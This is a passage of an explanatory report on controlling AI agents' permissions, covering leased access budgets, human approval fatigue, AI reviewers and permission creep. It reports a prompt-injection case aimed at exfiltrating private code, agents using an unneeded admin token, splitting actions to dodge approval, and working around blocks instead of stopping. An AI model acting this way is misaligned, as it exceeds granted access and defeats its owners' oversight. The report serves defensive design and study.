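A rule that judges each request separately can miss the danger in what the agent has accumulated. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose elastic least privilege, in which the agent pays for extra permissions for as long as it holds them. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a baseline, a small set of permissions that it always holds at no cost.
2. It can request anything in its envelope, the largest set that its owner is willing to let it have. Going beyond the envelope requires a change of policy.
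3. A program that issues credentials, which the agent cannot control, compares each request with the ceiling. This is a list of forbidden operations and combinations. In the main example, the ceiling follows Meta's Rule of Two and forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change something or communicate outside.
4. If the request passes, the issuer works out what the agent's extra permissions would cost per minute. It grants a lease if the agent's budget could pay that rate for ten minutes, and otherwise asks the owner.
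5. The agent pays until the lease expires or it gives the permission back. The budget refills steadily, but if it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost is:

cost per minute = (sum of the weights of the extra permissions) × 1/(1 − φ)

Read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3, and admin permission, which includes changing other people's access, 9. The symbol φ (phi) is the share of a forbidden combination of three properties that would be present if the issuer granted the request. With one property present, the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three, φ is 1 and the multiplier would be infinite, so the issuer refuses the request whatever the budget.

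The multiplier applies to every extra permission, so granting a new permission can make the ones the agent already holds riskier. The properties also stay with the session after a lease ends, because the model still has the text it read. If an agent has read private data, giving up that access doesn't make it safe for the agent to publish what it found.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the costs with an agent that fixes a failing build in a public code repository. Its baseline includes reading public issues, which strangers can write, so φ is already 1/3. The agent first spends six minutes reading the code to find the fault, at 1.5 units a minute, for a total of 9. It then adds write access, which raises φ to 2/3 and the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The surcharge increases the rate to 14, so six minutes of writing come to 84 units and the whole job comes to 93. If an agent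 took both permissions at once and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would be 240.

If the agent had taken both permissions at once but returned them after 12 minutes, the total would have been 144 units. Returning them early therefore accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, and reading before writing accounts for the other 51.

In a second example, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories, but its budget can't cover a ninth. The owner then sees a single request for 22 repositories during what should be a summary of public issues, which is easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts. When the budget runs out ten minutes later, the agent loses access to all eight. But only the ceiling prevents publication, by blocking the agent's attempts to post to a public repository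 before and after the private access ends.

The budget limits how long an agent can hold access, but not how much it can copy in that time. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds. If misuse of some access can't be undone, they would put that access under the ceiling or require approval for each use. They also assume that every credential the agent can use comes from the issuer, but the agent at PocketOS found a token in a file, and using it would not have counted against the budget.

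This is a proposal that nobody has tested in the field. Its examples are a short simulation, with numbers chosen to make the behaviour visible. It is also unknown whether models would respond to the costs. An agent might ignore them, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished, which in an outage could mean not opening the log that shows the fault.

### The shop's outage on a budget

Suppose the shop's agent has the metrics of all 40 services in its baseline, and the logs and customer records in its envelope. The metrics contain only numbers. The checkout log quotes text that customers typed, so it counts as untrusted input.

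| Extra permissions | Forbidden properties in the session | φ | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout log | Untrusted input | 1/3 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Read the checkout log and customer records | Untrusted input, sensitive data | 2/3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Read both and restart a service | All three | 1 | Refused |
| Read the checkout log and restart a service | Untrusted input, ability to change something | 2/3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

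The second read quadruples the agent's budget use because it also increases the number of units the first one uses. Even so, the budget would barely restrict the agent. With the example's capacity of 600 units and a refill of 5 units a minute, an agent using 6 a minute could continue for ten hours if it renewed its leases. The ceiling restricts it much more, because an agent that has opened customer records can't restart anything for the rest of its session.

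Refusing the restart would do little harm by itself, since a restart would not have fixed the shop's fault. But the same rule would stop the agent from restoring the connection limit. An agent that could foresee these restrictions might therefore leave customer records closed until the evidence pointed to them. That would have worked in this outage, because the records were irrelevant. But if a damaged customer record had caused the failure, the agent would have had to read it, and the rule would then have stopped the agent from repairing it.

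The shop could pass the repair to a separate session. Parkinson and colleagues warn that a new session doesn't help if it reads the same material, so the hand-off must contain neither private data nor text from outsiders. The diagnosing agent could fill in a fixed form with the service, the setting, the current value and the proposed value, and ordinary software could check each entry. A completed form such as "Address lookup, connection limit, 20, 200" leaves little room for a hidden instruction or somebody's address.

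Alternatively, the engineer on call can approve that one change as an exception. This is quicker to set up and suits repairs that don't fit a form, but it relies on the engineer to notice if the agent has been misled.

The arrangement also depends on correct labels. Address lookup's log probably contains customers' home addresses as well as text they typed, so reading it alone would bring in two of the three properties and use 3 units a minute. If software replaced the addresses with placeholders, reading the log would use only 1.5 units a minute, and the agent could still make a repair. But if somebody labelled the original log free of private data, the issuer would permit the combination that the ceiling forbids.

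### How carefully people approve requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of a coding agent's prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

In an experiment described in the later post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study, and partway through each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so an engineer responsible for a live shop might be more careful.

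The classifier makes mistakes too. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it allowed 17% of them. In most of those misses, it correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the shared history. An engineer's instruction to "fix checkout" is at least as ambiguous. For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

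People can't review an action properly if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), products give people the most information about plans and file edits, and the least about single commands, which account for most prompts.

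Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject some plans because they prefer another approach, but the gap suggests that people engage with a proposal they can understand. This is a reason to ask the shop's engineer to approve a whole repair plan, like those Bindschaedler's system checks, rather than each command.

Whoever approves a request for more access should not rely mainly on the agent's own description of it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a request show the software's warning before the agent's explanation, because a model can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. For a restart at the shop, the software could warn that tax, pricing and checkout depend on address lookup and that the agent has read text from customers during the session.

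*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from a simulation of tired approvers that reducing the number of approval prompts helps only if the important ones remain. An agent in its tests could also avoid approval by splitting a payment into smaller ones, unless the policy limited the total. An agent repairing the shop could similarly avoid approval by moving traffic 1% at a time, so the shop would need to limit the total shift as well as each step.

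### Requests in the middle of the night

No study appears to have examined engineers who approve agents' requests during a night-time outage. An engineer woken at 2:33, when the alarm for Amazon's Kiro went off, may have seen no other prompts that night, so repeated prompts should be less of a problem than in a long coding session. But that engineer is tired, knows customers are waiting, and may be reluctant to refuse what looks like a quick fix.

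The engineer may also not wake up. Four of the five harnesses tested in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for an answer. The paper recommends that software never answer a request automatically, which is sensible for a dangerous change, but the outage continues while the request waits. In the example by Parkinson and colleagues, an unanswered request expires after 30 minutes, while the shop's engineer had customers ordering again within 15 minutes of the first failed orders. The shop could pass an unanswered request to a second engineer after five minutes and let the agent keep reading in the meantime.

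One option in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* is to let people refuse a request while their phone is locked, but require them to unlock it to approve one. Unlocking takes a few seconds, but it makes it harder for someone half asleep to approve a change, such as a restart, with one tap.

Companies could also settle more of these questions during the day, but people may be reluctant to commit themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting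 something, and accessing private information.

The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. After adjusting for other differences, Yan found that this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than the group that approved everything individually. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 when asked. The participants were not engineers and the actions were everyday errands, so the numbers may not apply to outages. Still, a policy of asking the engineer on call about every difficult case leaves the hardest decisions until the middle of an outage, which is a bad time to make them.

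The shop could decide in advance that its agent may always read configuration history during an incident and may never delete a database. The agent could then ask only about changes where the answer depends on the circumstances, such as restarting a busy service.

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may misjudge whether an operation is authorised. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested eight reviewers on the same operations with valid and invalid authorisation, such as a refund before and after somebody had withdrawn the right to issue it. Two reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly, while another allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

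One of the two previously perfect reviewers wrongly approved one of a further 1,215 requests. With the other added as a second check, the pair avoided that mistake but rejected 171 legitimate requests, each of which could delay the repair during an outage. Ordinary policy software had supplied the correct answers to all 1,215, so a company that can write its rules precisely enough for such software may not need a model to apply them.

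### How agents respond to a refusal

An escalation system only works if the agent asks for access instead of looking for a way around the limit. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a file of written rules in the code repository affected this behaviour in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the last running a DeepSeek model. In most of the tests, a filter that he called a gate blocked and recorded the agent's forbidden requests to a simulated service.

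In one set of tasks, the approved route to the service refused the agent's request, and a documented older route, marked "do not use", would have completed the job. Behind the gate, the agents stopped and reported the refusal in all 30 runs, 15 with the rules file and 15 without it, though in one run the agent tried the older route first.

Other tasks were more like the situation at PocketOS. The agent's own token had expired, a more powerful one was in a file it did not need, and the documentation described a destructive command as an incident procedure. Agents asked for confirmation before the destructive step in only 8 to 11 of every 15 runs. OpenCode used the more powerful token in all five of its runs without the rules file. With the rules file, it tried once to use an administrator's token on the forbidden route, and the gate blocked it.

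Across the three kinds of task with a gate, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate stopped every attempt. In one run, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests before giving up. Claude Code and Codex made no such attempt in 60 runs.

Dhuri draws no conclusion about whether the rules file changed the agents' behaviour at these boundaries. The samples were too small, and a mistake in his script always put both groups, with and without the file, behind the gate. He had also turned off the agents' permission prompts, so the study doesn't show how well those would have worked. The gate succeeded because he could list the forbidden requests in advance, which is easier for a simulated service than for an unfamiliar production system.

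Agents do not always stop when they meet a restriction. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic said in an October 2026 disclosure that most of the unintended actions by its models involved working around a restriction instead of stopping, which it called persistence.

Persistence can be useful, as when agents in Boundary-Bench found permitted workarounds. But it is dangerous in production if the agent treats a deliberate refusal as another technical obstacle. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, watched the agent continue with another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit.

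Refusals with more detail than "access denied" might help an agent decide what to do next. In elastic least privilege, a refusal includes its cause (the ceiling, the envelope or the budget) and any alternative that would use less of the budget. An agent that has only run short of budget can then ask the owner for more, while one that has reached the ceiling knows that more requests will not help.

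Anthropic tells Claude Code to look for a safer method when an action is blocked and not to work around the block. The software hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the run. For an unattended agent at the shop, ending the run would be a poor result unless the agent had already recorded its findings and alerted the engineer.

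### When temporary access should become permanent

If an agent requests the same permission in nearly every investigation, its baseline access is probably too small. Suppose the shop's agent has needed the configuration history of address lookup in eight of its last ten investigations. Granting a new lease each time adds delay and, if a person has to approve the lease, another routine prompt.

Parkinson and colleagues propose that software count these requests and, once a permission passes a chosen threshold, suggest that the owner change the baseline. The owner must approve the change, and the new baseline must stay within the ceiling. A company may also forbid its agents from permanently holding access that is acceptable for a few minutes. Frequent use shows that a permission is useful to an agent, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

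The software also suggests removing baseline permissions that the agent has not used for a while. Without removals, the agent's access would grow through a series of reasonable decisions, a process known as permission creep. If the shop's baseline began with 40 metrics sources and the owner added one other source a month, the baseline would cover half of the shop's 200 sources after five years.

Bistolfi and colleagues attribute this permission creep to access being easier to grant than to revoke. They cite a breach at Microsoft where an attacker got in through an old test account that had accumulated powerful permissions over the years. AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions after each access error without checking whether the agent should have that access, and recommends a quarterly review.

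Individual users create the same problem when they permanently allow a type of command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything the user can.

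Offering people narrower choices may slow this down. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 users habitually chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. When offered permissions with limits, such as sending email only to addresses at one company, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the usual prompts. An engineer at the shop could similarly let the agent read only one service's logs, and only during incidents.

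Removing unused permissions is harder for incident response than for routine work, because an agent may need some of them only once every few years. A review of the past quarter would probably have marked access to the configuration history of address lookup as unnecessary just before the outage. Under elastic least privilege, the owner can take a rarely used permission out of the baseline but leave it in the envelope, so the agent doesn't hold it by default but can lease it when a trace leads to the system it covers.
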